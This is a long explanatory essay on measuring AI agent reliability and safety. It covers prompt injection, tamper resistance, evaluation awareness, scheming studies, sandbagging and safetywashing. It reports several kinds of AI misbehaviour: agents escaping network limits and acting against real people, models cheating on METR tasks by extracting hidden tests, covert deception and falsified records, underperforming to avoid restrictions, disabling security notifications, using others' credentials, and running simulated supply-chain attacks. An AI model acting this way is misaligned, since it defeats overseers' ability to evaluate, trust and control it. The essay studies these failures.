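The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first had 165 tasks involving web browsing, files and reasoning over several steps. The second had 26 airline customer-service tasks, including refunds and cancellations. The agents did every task five times under the same conditions. They also worked with reworded instructions, changed data formats and tools that failed at random, and rated their own confidence after each task.

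Over those two years, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the more open-ended tasks. The agents mostly coped with broken tools, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Newer models predicted their overall success rate more accurately, but on the open-ended tasks they had not become noticeably better at identifying which answers were wrong. An agent that reports 70% confidence after every errand and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the developer choose which errands a person should check.

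Safety improved more clearly, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. The most common violation in customer service was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The consistency measure makes the slow progress harder to interpret because it gives a perfect score to an agent that fails every time. An agent whose success rate on every task rises from 20% to 80% scores 0.36 both before and after, although customers would notice a large improvement. The results on rewording and on recognising mistakes do not have this problem, so they are stronger evidence that reliability has lagged behind capability.

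The study also has ordinary limits. It used only two sets of tasks, ran the models with one software setup for each, and relied on an AI judge to score safety. The newest models it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than those behind OpenAI's dots.

Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent with perfect accuracy would be reliable, but say that current models are far from that on realistic tasks. This answers a possible objection that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. The answer is stronger at scale, because an agent that handles a million refunds with 99% accuracy still makes 10,000 mistakes, and it matters a great deal whether anyone can identify them.

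They also argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. A programmer who reviews an agent's code can tolerate the agent failing unpredictably 10% of the time, but a customer whose agent files refunds overnight cannot.

### Open-weight models

The developer of a closed model can watch for attacks, suspend accounts after repeated attempts, and fix a weakness once someone finds it. With an open-weight model, attackers can try as often as they like on their own computers without being detected. They can also publish a modified copy, so others may not need to repeat the attack.

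For these models, the useful measure is how much work it takes to undo a safeguard, which researchers express in training steps, amount of text or computing power. They call a safeguard tamper-resistant if undoing it takes a lot of work.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the filtering experiment that the Singapore Consensus cites. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents that contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords. In a less strict version, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents for the last part of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

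The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is only about 0.05% as much text as the models were originally trained on, and a determined attacker with enough money could go much further. The researchers also tested for dangerous expertise with multiple-choice questions, which only indirectly measure what someone could do with the model.

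Filtering also does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies, for instance through a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering also works on models trained on protein sequences. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at modelling those proteins without harming their performance on others. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging because capable models tend to be large. However, the paper still describes protecting open-weight models as an unsolved problem.

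Filtering is probably best suited to narrow subjects that most users don't need. Cyberattacks are an urgent case but a harder one, because programmers need much of the same knowledge to find and fix faults. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If a closed model gains a dangerous cyber ability in January, an open-weight model may have it by summer, and its developer will be unable to withdraw the model after release.

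### Whether limits can replace robustness

A developer who cannot stop every attack may still be able to make a hijacked agent nearly harmless. Suppose the refund agent can contact only stores where the customer has bought something, and can send money only to the card that paid. A fraudster who hijacked it could file pointless requests but not steal the refund. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold however persuasive the injected text is.

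Microsoft has developed a more general version of this idea called FIDES. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, it controls how information flows through an agent to rule out hidden instructions by design. In principle, such software records where information came from and prevents untrusted text from triggering sensitive actions. Unlike adversarial training, this can offer a guarantee.

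The drawback is that useful work often depends on untrusted text. The refund agent has to read the store's policy and act on it, so it cannot do its job if the software stops web pages from influencing refund requests at all. OpenAI's dots can connect to thousands of services and use their owners' passwords, and customers pay for that broad access.

Attackers already exploit wide permissions. Ox Security, a company that sells protection against such attacks, examined 542,207 software components in 2026, including "skills", which are packaged instructions that people add to their agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 26% of the skills Ox Security flagged as suspicious contained prompt injections or similar manipulation, while none ran malicious code during installation. An attacker doesn't need malicious code if the agent already has permission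 to do the damage. The percentage covers only flagged skills, so it doesn't show how common these attacks are overall.

Limits on agents can also fail. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents escaped their network restrictions by exploiting software inside the company, then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. The article summarises a review by OWASP, a software security organisation, which concluded that written instructions alone cannot reliably contain agents. OWASP recommends isolating agents from networks, giving them credentials with limited access and monitoring what they do.

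AISI had a similar problem when it gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation. In a few runs, the agents took action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work. A refund agent is much less likely to break out, because AISI's agents were attempting cyberattacks as part of a test. But a small business could probably get containment wrong too, since both OpenAI and a government security institute did.

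An agent can fail while staying within its limits. One that refunds $30 instead of $300 has done nothing its permissions forbid, and wrong amounts were the most common violation in the customer-service tests. Limits on actions also do little about a jailbreak that extracts dangerous knowledge, because the harm happens when someone uses that knowledge elsewhere. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove the developer's limits.

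Limits on an agent's actions work best when the permitted actions are few and reversible. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so it makes sense to restrict irreversible actions most tightly. With a short list of permitted actions, a developer could reasonably let an imperfectly robust agent request refunds. The agent would have to be far more robust to manage a customer's bank account, because that job requires the power to move money.

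## Evaluation: whether test results predict behaviour in use

Before letting the refund agent file requests, its developer would probably run thousands of trial errands and count how often the agent files a request without approval. But the release decision depends on how often the agent will do this with customers. The trials support that decision only if they predict the rate among customers well enough to show whether it is acceptable.

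A rough prediction can be enough. Suppose the developer can accept one unapproved request in 1,000 errands. If the rate estimated from the trials is one in 100,000, releasing the agent would still be the right decision even if the true rate were 50 times higher. If the estimate is one in 2,000, a true rate only three times higher would make release the wrong decision. So the developer also has to know how far its test results usually are from what happens in use.

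### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability tests measure what a model can do, and propensity tests measure what it tends to do. A tester would measure the refund agent's capability for forgery by telling it to forge a customer's approval and seeing whether the result could fool the store. The tester would measure its propensity by giving it an ordinary errand, having the customer stop replying the day before the refund deadline, and seeing whether the agent forges an approval on its own.

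An agent that fails a capability test may be unable to do the task, or the tester may have given it a bad prompt or the wrong tools. Capability tests are therefore better at showing that a dangerous ability exists than at ruling one out. The results of a propensity test may not hold in situations the test left out. For example, ten thousand trials with customers who answer promptly reveal little about what the agent does when a customer stops replying.

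*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an AISI propensity test of whether models acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company would sabotage safety research. The testers also examined whether the models could distinguish the simulation from real use.

If a developer can show that a model is unable to do something dangerous, it doesn't need to know whether the model would try. METR (2026) focused on capability for roughly this reason when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models, but expected alignment to matter more as models improve. That shift had begun by the end of the year. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's judgement that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI therefore has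 to rely on the models' propensities and the safeguards around them to argue that they are safe, because it can't argue that they are bad at hacking.

### From a task to a claim about use

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of how researchers build tests. From 46,114 articles at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, the team selected 445 that introduced benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them) for language models. Twenty-nine experts reviewed these articles for construct validity, a term from psychology for how well a score supports claims about something nobody can observe directly, such as a model's honesty. Almost every article had a weakness at some stage, from defining what the benchmark measured to drawing conclusions from the scores.

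The first step is to define what the test measures. About 78% of the articles gave a definition, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem, because people disagree about what counts as "harmless". A test of the refund agent's honesty would have the same problem. One tester might pass an agent that doesn't mention the lost warranty, while another fails it for leaving out something the customer would want to know.

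The tester then chooses tasks. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 12% used only material that was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score would not predict how the model handles larger numbers. The questions may also have appeared in the model's training data. On GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics, models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests that they had partly memorised the originals.

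Of the benchmarks, 81% scored answers at least partly by whether they exactly matched a correct one. That works for sums but not for judging whether a report is misleading. A simple scoring rule can also reward the wrong behaviour. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes an agent that had to list lakes above a certain size and cite a web page. It found the right lakes but had no page to cite, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited that. A program that checked only for correct names and a working link would have given it full marks.

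Chance can also mislead the tester. Suppose one version of the refund agent succeeds on 160 of its 200 trial errands and another on 168 of a different 200. The second scores four percentage points higher, but two equally good agents would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. Only 16% of the reviewed benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

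The last step is to draw conclusions about real-world behaviour from the test results. About half the articles offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid, but only 31% compared it with a more realistic setting. The lack of such a comparison is the most serious of the defects for a release decision, because a well-defined, carefully scored test can still predict little about behaviour in use. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review on an online forum, points out that models that look identical under a test may still behave differently in deployment.

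The review covered conference papers, so it left out tests that companies build privately. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately. Company tests can also miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before it restored limited use.

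### How long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can do

METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a test result can depend on one scoring rule. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds in 50% of attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the model attempts more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR estimates the time horizon from how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

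GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules for handling such attempts.

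| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

None of these rules shows what the model could have done without cheating. If METR counts cheating as failure, as it normally does, the result is too low whenever the model cheated on a task it could have solved properly. If METR counts cheating as success, the result partly measures the model's skill at finding loopholes. When METR left out the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

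METR didn't consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded, from other scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. METR also believes that the wording of its prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The model's tendency to cheat had made a test of its capability unreliable, and better statistics would not have fixed this. The test would need tasks that are harder to cheat on, or instructions that make the model less inclined to try.

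### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Unlike cheating, evaluation awareness may leave no trace in what a model does, because a model that recognises a test can behave better than usual.

One way researchers measure this awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) treats the ability to tell as a capability, separate from a model's propensity to wonder whether it is being tested and act on its conclusion. It cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts on which the best of nine frontier models scored 0.83, or 0.95 on transcripts of agents. A score of 0.83 means that, given a random transcript from a test and a random one from real use, the model would rate the test transcript as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

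Researchers can also look for awareness of being tested in a model's activations, with the linear probes that developers use to monitor agents. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with scores above 0.7 at the best layer. The models may not use that information, however.

The remaining method is to read the chain of thought for remarks about testing. Such remarks vary in confidence, so the rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026) grades "this is likely a test" higher than a clear but less confident remark.

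These measures can produce very different results for the same model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared three of them on OpenAI's GPT-5.2: real ChatGPT conversations, a simulation built from real conversations, and a set of tests for scheming.

| Measure | Real use | Simulated use | Scheming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls the transcript a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% |
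| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.80% |
| The model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% |

When asked, a separate copy of the model recognised practically every scheming test as a test, although the original model had mentioned being tested in only about a quarter of them. The absence of such a mention in the chain of thought is therefore poor evidence that a model is unaware. The copy's answers don't prove that the original model was aware, though, because it may never have considered the question. The copy relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, and it recognised ordinary programming and mathematics benchmarks almost as reliably.

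OpenAI calls the behaviour in the last row metagaming, by analogy with a player who uses knowledge from outside the game. The company's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traces how the behaviour grew in its o3 model. During one stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve capabilities, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training contained no alignment tests. A likely explanation is that thinking about how a task is scored helps a model score well, so ordinary training rewards such thinking.

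According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reported more signs of awareness of being tested in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. He extrapolates that future versions will always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes course.

### The anti-scheming study

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, not to scheme, but could not fully explain why the training worked. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how they measured "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They taught the models a short list of principles, beginning with a ban on covert actions and strategic deception, and trained them to reason about these principles before acting.

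Other researchers independently built the 26 evaluations, which had more than 180 environments, so that the models would not just repeat what they had practised. After training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though a few serious failures remained.

However, the trained models also recognised tests more often, and this awareness caused some of their good behaviour. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed reasoning about being in a test from the models' chains of thought, and decreased when they inserted it.

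The headline figures cannot show how much of the improvement comes from models recognising tests. Suppose a model acts covertly in 15% of the situations it takes to be real. After training, it recognises 97% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but is otherwise unchanged. It will act covertly in 15% of the remaining 3%, or 0.45% of all tests. That rate is nearly as low as o3's, but the model is as deceptive as before with anyone it believes to be a real user.

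OpenAI had some evidence that the real improvement was greater than this. In separate conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, the training reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. The methods differ, so the two reductions are not directly comparable, and OpenAI does not fully understand why this reduction was smaller. The training probably made the models more honest, but a developer would be unwise to expect a thirtyfold improvement in use.

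The same ambiguity affects any test in which misbehaviour disappears. In a test that tempts a model to falsify safety records, an intermediate version of o3 falsified them 95.2% of the time and reasoned about grading or oversight in 54.9% of cases. For the released version, the figures were 0.7% and 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

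METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating because OpenAI had detected and reported such misbehaviour, which suggested that it would also detect something worse. METR said it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. If a developer used this reasoning to dismiss every good result, no test could ever count in a model's favour. The developer needs separate evidence about why the behaviour improved, such as an experiment that changes what the model believes about the test.

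### When models do worse in the test

Awareness of being tested does not always make models look better than they are, so testers cannot treat the results as a best case. An OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published in November 2026, compared six models' behaviour on a test called "Respecting Warnings" with their behaviour in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

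In 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model, the models wrote that they were being evaluated, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Their success seems to have depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions.

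The refund agent could make the same mistake. Suppose it reads on the store's website that a price match will cancel the customer's warranty. If it believes someone is testing its resistance to prompt injection, it may treat the warning as a trick and carry on, whereas it might have stopped to ask a real customer.

So a developer cannot correct for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed margin to the results, because the error may go in either direction. OpenAI points out that the test was still useful for choosing between models, since those that did better on it also tended to do better in real use. However, the study covered only six models and matched test cases to real ones approximately. It also concerned models that misread what someone wanted. A model that was hiding its aims would have a reason to look better in tests, so the finding does little to remove the worry raised by the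 anti-scheming study.

### OpenAI's three approaches

In December 2026, OpenAI described how it combines fixed tests for known failures with other evidence. For the GPT-6.2 models, the fixed tests checked whether agents bypass explicit refusals of permission, conceal obstacles from users, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Because the tasks stay the same, OpenAI can see whether a known fault has returned in a new model. The tests can't reveal a fault that nobody has thought of, and tasks that seemed realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next.

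Observing agents during training and use can reveal such faults, because people give agents tasks that no tester would invent. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include security notifications and disabled them. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misbehaviour, and may change or pause a run in response.

But observation shows only what the monitors detect. Rare failures may take a long time to appear, and some failures are too dangerous to wait for. When a safeguard blocks an action, OpenAI cannot see what the agent would have done next. Most of the internal work is AI research, so it may not reveal how an agent treats a customer who wants a refund.

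The third approach is automated behavioural auditing, in which an AI agent searches for ways to make another model misbehave. The auditor changes the task or its surroundings, watches what the model does, and uses the result to plan its next attempt. OpenAI's auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and making up replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI then builds fixed tests from what the auditors find.

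Anthropic used a similar agent in 2025 to examine OpenAI's models. The agent produced thousands of simulated conversations in unusual settings, which the researchers assessed using Claude's summaries and their own reading. Such a search covers far more situations than people could write by hand.

An auditor can show that a failure is possible, but this is little evidence of how common the failure is. If the auditor needs 5,000 attempts to make the refund agent forge an approval, customers might never encounter the conditions that led to the forgery, or they might encounter them every day. OpenAI similarly warned in 2025 that the results of its stress tests of Anthropic's models did not directly represent real-world misbehaviour. When an auditor finds nothing, the developer has to know how often the auditor finds faults that do exist.

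A developer could use all three methods on the refund agent. If an auditor gets the agent to forge an approval, the developer can search records of real errands for similar conditions and estimate how often they arise. The developer can then build a fixed test to check whether retraining has removed the fault. However, a model that recognises artificial settings may behave differently in fixed tests and audits than in real use, and only observing real use would reveal the difference.

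### Getting a model to show its full ability

Observing a model's behaviour is less useful for finding dangerous capabilities, because a model may never use an ability until someone asks for it. Before release, testers therefore have to draw out everything the model can do, which they call elicitation. They can give it better tools, remove its refusals, let it try many times, or train it on similar tasks.

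Testers who make too little effort to draw out a model's abilities can miss much of what it can do. Bean and colleagues mention work by Phuong and others in which the best scores came from answers the models were unlikely to give, so the models could do the tasks but seldom did. If a model finds a working attack on 5% of its attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but an attacker can keep trying until one works.

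Elicitation gets harder if the model sandbags. In one test, OpenAI and Apollo told o3 that a score above a certain level would prevent its deployment. An earlier version of the model acted against the testers' intentions in 1.7% of runs, and the released version in 10.8%. OpenAI believes that the model's concern about deployment or restrictions on its abilities was at least part of the reason.

The researchers also ran a version in which a score below that level would prevent deployment. During the reinforcement learning they studied, reasoning about the test increased only when the model had an incentive to do badly. This comparison is useful because the incentive changes while the questions and subject stay the same. Testers can look for sandbagging the same way, by checking whether a model scores lower when a high score has unwelcome consequences. The method would miss a model that underperforms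 in both versions regardless of what testers tell it.

Sandbagging is most damaging when a developer relies on a model being unable to do serious harm. If a propensity test is unreliable, the developer may still have evidence that the model could not do much harm. But if the model can convincingly hide its abilities, the developer loses that evidence too. The sandbagging rates measured so far come from artificial tests that gave the model an explicit reason to underperform, so they don't show that sandbagging is common in ordinary evaluations.

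### What would show that evaluation had matured

The most convincing evidence that test results predict behaviour in use would be a record of accurate predictions. Before release, a developer would publish how often it expected each kind of misbehaviour. After release, it would count how often each kind occurred, using the same method, and publish the comparison.

Williams and colleagues have come closest to this. They took real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the resulting rates as forecasts that they could compare with the new model's real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

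In 13 cases, the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were correct in 7, little better than chance.

The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they were closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed substantially. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real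 system, which engineers may be able to fix.

The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real results, but they had updated their method after the model's release, so these were also not quite predictions made in advance. OpenAI's graders produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, so any kind of deception the graders could not recognise would be missing from both.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change the world. Testing an unreleased refund agent on real stores risks causing the harm that the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the responses of software tools in coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. With no extra information, the imitation fooled an AI judge 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code and records of past responses, the rate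 rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. A developer has no copy of an unfamiliar store's software, so the result may not extend to the refund agent.

Outsiders could make some forecasts themselves. When the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. That would be accurate enough to reveal a large problem, at least in ordinary chat.

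A mature forecast for the refund agent might be that it will file between two and six unapproved requests per 100,000 errands in its first three months. The developer would publish the range and the counting method before release, and an independent body would count the requests. One correct forecast could be luck, but a series of them, including some for models whose behaviour changed sharply, would show how far to trust the next one.

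Such a record can't cover the rarest failures. If a disaster occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it, and nobody should wait for real disasters to check the forecast. Testers would have to create conditions that make such a failure more likely, measure how often it happens there, and estimate how often those conditions arise in use. Williams and colleagues suggest a version of this for future work. This approach would still miss failures that depend on a new ability or tool, because earlier conversations contain no examples of people using one.

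## Telling progress in safety from progress in capability

If the refund agent files fewer unapproved requests after an update, the cause may be a general gain in capability, even if its developer credits the company's safety research. For example, the new version might lose fewer customers' warranties because it reads store policies more carefully, which it would have done even if the company had no safety researchers.

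People who want safety research to come before deployment need to know whether it is advancing, and a rising safety score may not show that. A more capable agent can also do more damage when it goes wrong, so better scores don't always mean less risk.

### The "safetywashing" study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety advances.

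They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics and medicine. They rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A standard technique called principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of benchmarks on which the models differed most:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here each z is a model's rescaled score on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. With only two benchmarks whose scores tended to rise together, both weights would be about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.42, while a model one standard deviation above average on the first and one below on the second would score 0. In the study, this single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results.

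The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. Without ties, the rank correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other.

Suppose a developer gives five versions of the refund agent a quiz on refund law and also measures how often each version waits for approval when a customer stops replying.

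| Version | Capability score | Refund-law quiz | Waits for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | 48% | 91% |
| B | −0.9 | 55% | 97% |
| C | 0.2 | 71% | 84% |
| D | 1.1 | 66% | 94% |
| E | 1.6 | 83% | 88% |

The versions rank almost the same on the quiz as on capability, with only C and D swapped. Σd² is 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. The developer could probably raise the quiz score just by building a more capable model. For waiting, Σd² is 26 and the correlation is −0.3, so greater capability would not explain an improvement well.

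Ren and colleagues called a correlation below 0.40 low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of about 0.82 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer. Some of their results were:

| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in scalable oversight experiments) | 0.89 |
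| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer (used to measure alignment) | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

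"Safetywashing" found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined correlated closely with capability or the computing power used in training. More capable models were better at recognising what is right, as measured by ETHICS, but the Sycophancy benchmark showed that they were also more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Similarly, an AI agent that handles refunds could answer test questions about forgery correctly and still forge an approval.

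The formula used to score a safety property can also make the score depend on capability. Suppose one agent gets refunds on 60% of errands and always reports 60% confidence, while another succeeds on 90% and always reports 100%. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident. The Brier score averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, and lower is better. The second agent still scores better, 0.10 against 0.24, because it succeeds more often. Calibration error compares stated confidence only with the actual success rate, so it correctly ranks the first agent higher. Across language models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for calibration error.

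### Objections to the method

Ren and colleagues accept that capability can improve safety properties, so they argue that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that more capable models will still have. That is sensible advice for allocating research effort. But customers have no reason to care whether safety research or general capability made an agent safer, and a developer deciding whether to release the agent needs to know how safe it is.

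The correlations also don't show that capability caused the higher scores, because companies that could afford larger models may have spent more on safety training too. With only 26 models, the estimates are imprecise. The study's correlation of 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.8.

The study is less convincing on scalable oversight. It treats QuALITY and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, as tests of models, and finds that capable models do well on them. Oversight researchers can instead use such questions to compare supervision methods on the same model, so that a difference in capability cannot explain the result. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to stop following such conventions once a benchmark becomes popular. For example, the designers of BBQ, a bias test, included a set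 of questions with clear answers only as a comparison, but Google DeepMind reported scores on those questions as a safety result.

The correlations between capability and safety can change as training methods do. In 2024, more capable models were somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks. By 2026, OpenAI was training models against an automated attacker, and GPT-6 Astra was both more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and harder to jailbreak. A correlation calculated from the older models would be a poor guide to these two. By contrast, a later study of agents by Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over two years while reliability improved only slightly. Developers therefore need to recalculate the correlations for each generation, as the 2024 study recommends.

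### Did alignment improve from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and called it "our most aligned model". In one of OpenAI's main tests, models worked in email, messaging, sales and other office software. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task could be finished safely. OpenAI counted how often each model caused a misaligned outcome, such as leaking data or making an unauthorised purchase.

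| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome, without confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any misaligned outcome, with confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, without confirmation policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with confirmation policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The confirmation policy is a set of instructions telling the model when to stop and ask the user. Users get it by default, so the fall from 8.0% to 3.0% with it is closer to what they would experience than the fall from 18.8% to 3.4% without it. For a refund agent, the most relevant figures are those for unauthorised transactions with the policy, which improved even less.

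Greater capability alone probably doesn't explain the gain. OpenAI also tested Luna and Terra, two other models in the GPT-5.6 family. Sol did best on a professional health benchmark, followed by Terra and then Luna, but Terra had the lowest rate of misaligned outcomes without the policy, at 13.5%, compared with 18.8% for Sol and 19.7% for Luna. Three models are too few to be conclusive, but the results suggest that Astra's training made much of the difference. Part of the gain may also be a recovery from an earlier decline, because OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks.

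Apollo Research found an even larger improvement in a simulated research task, where Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. But Astra often wrote that it was being tested, and Apollo had only three days. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

AISI's results suggest the opposite. AISI gave the models difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. The models could then carry out a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. In some runs, Astra invented identities and made useful contributions to a simulated software project to win the trust of the project's developers before submitting malicious code.

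AISI reported on 28 September that Astra did this more often than previous OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives rates of 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. OpenAI's system card, published earlier that month, gives a rate of 12% for Astra (60 of 499 runs). Because the two Astra figures differ so much, the comparison between models is more informative than the exact rate.

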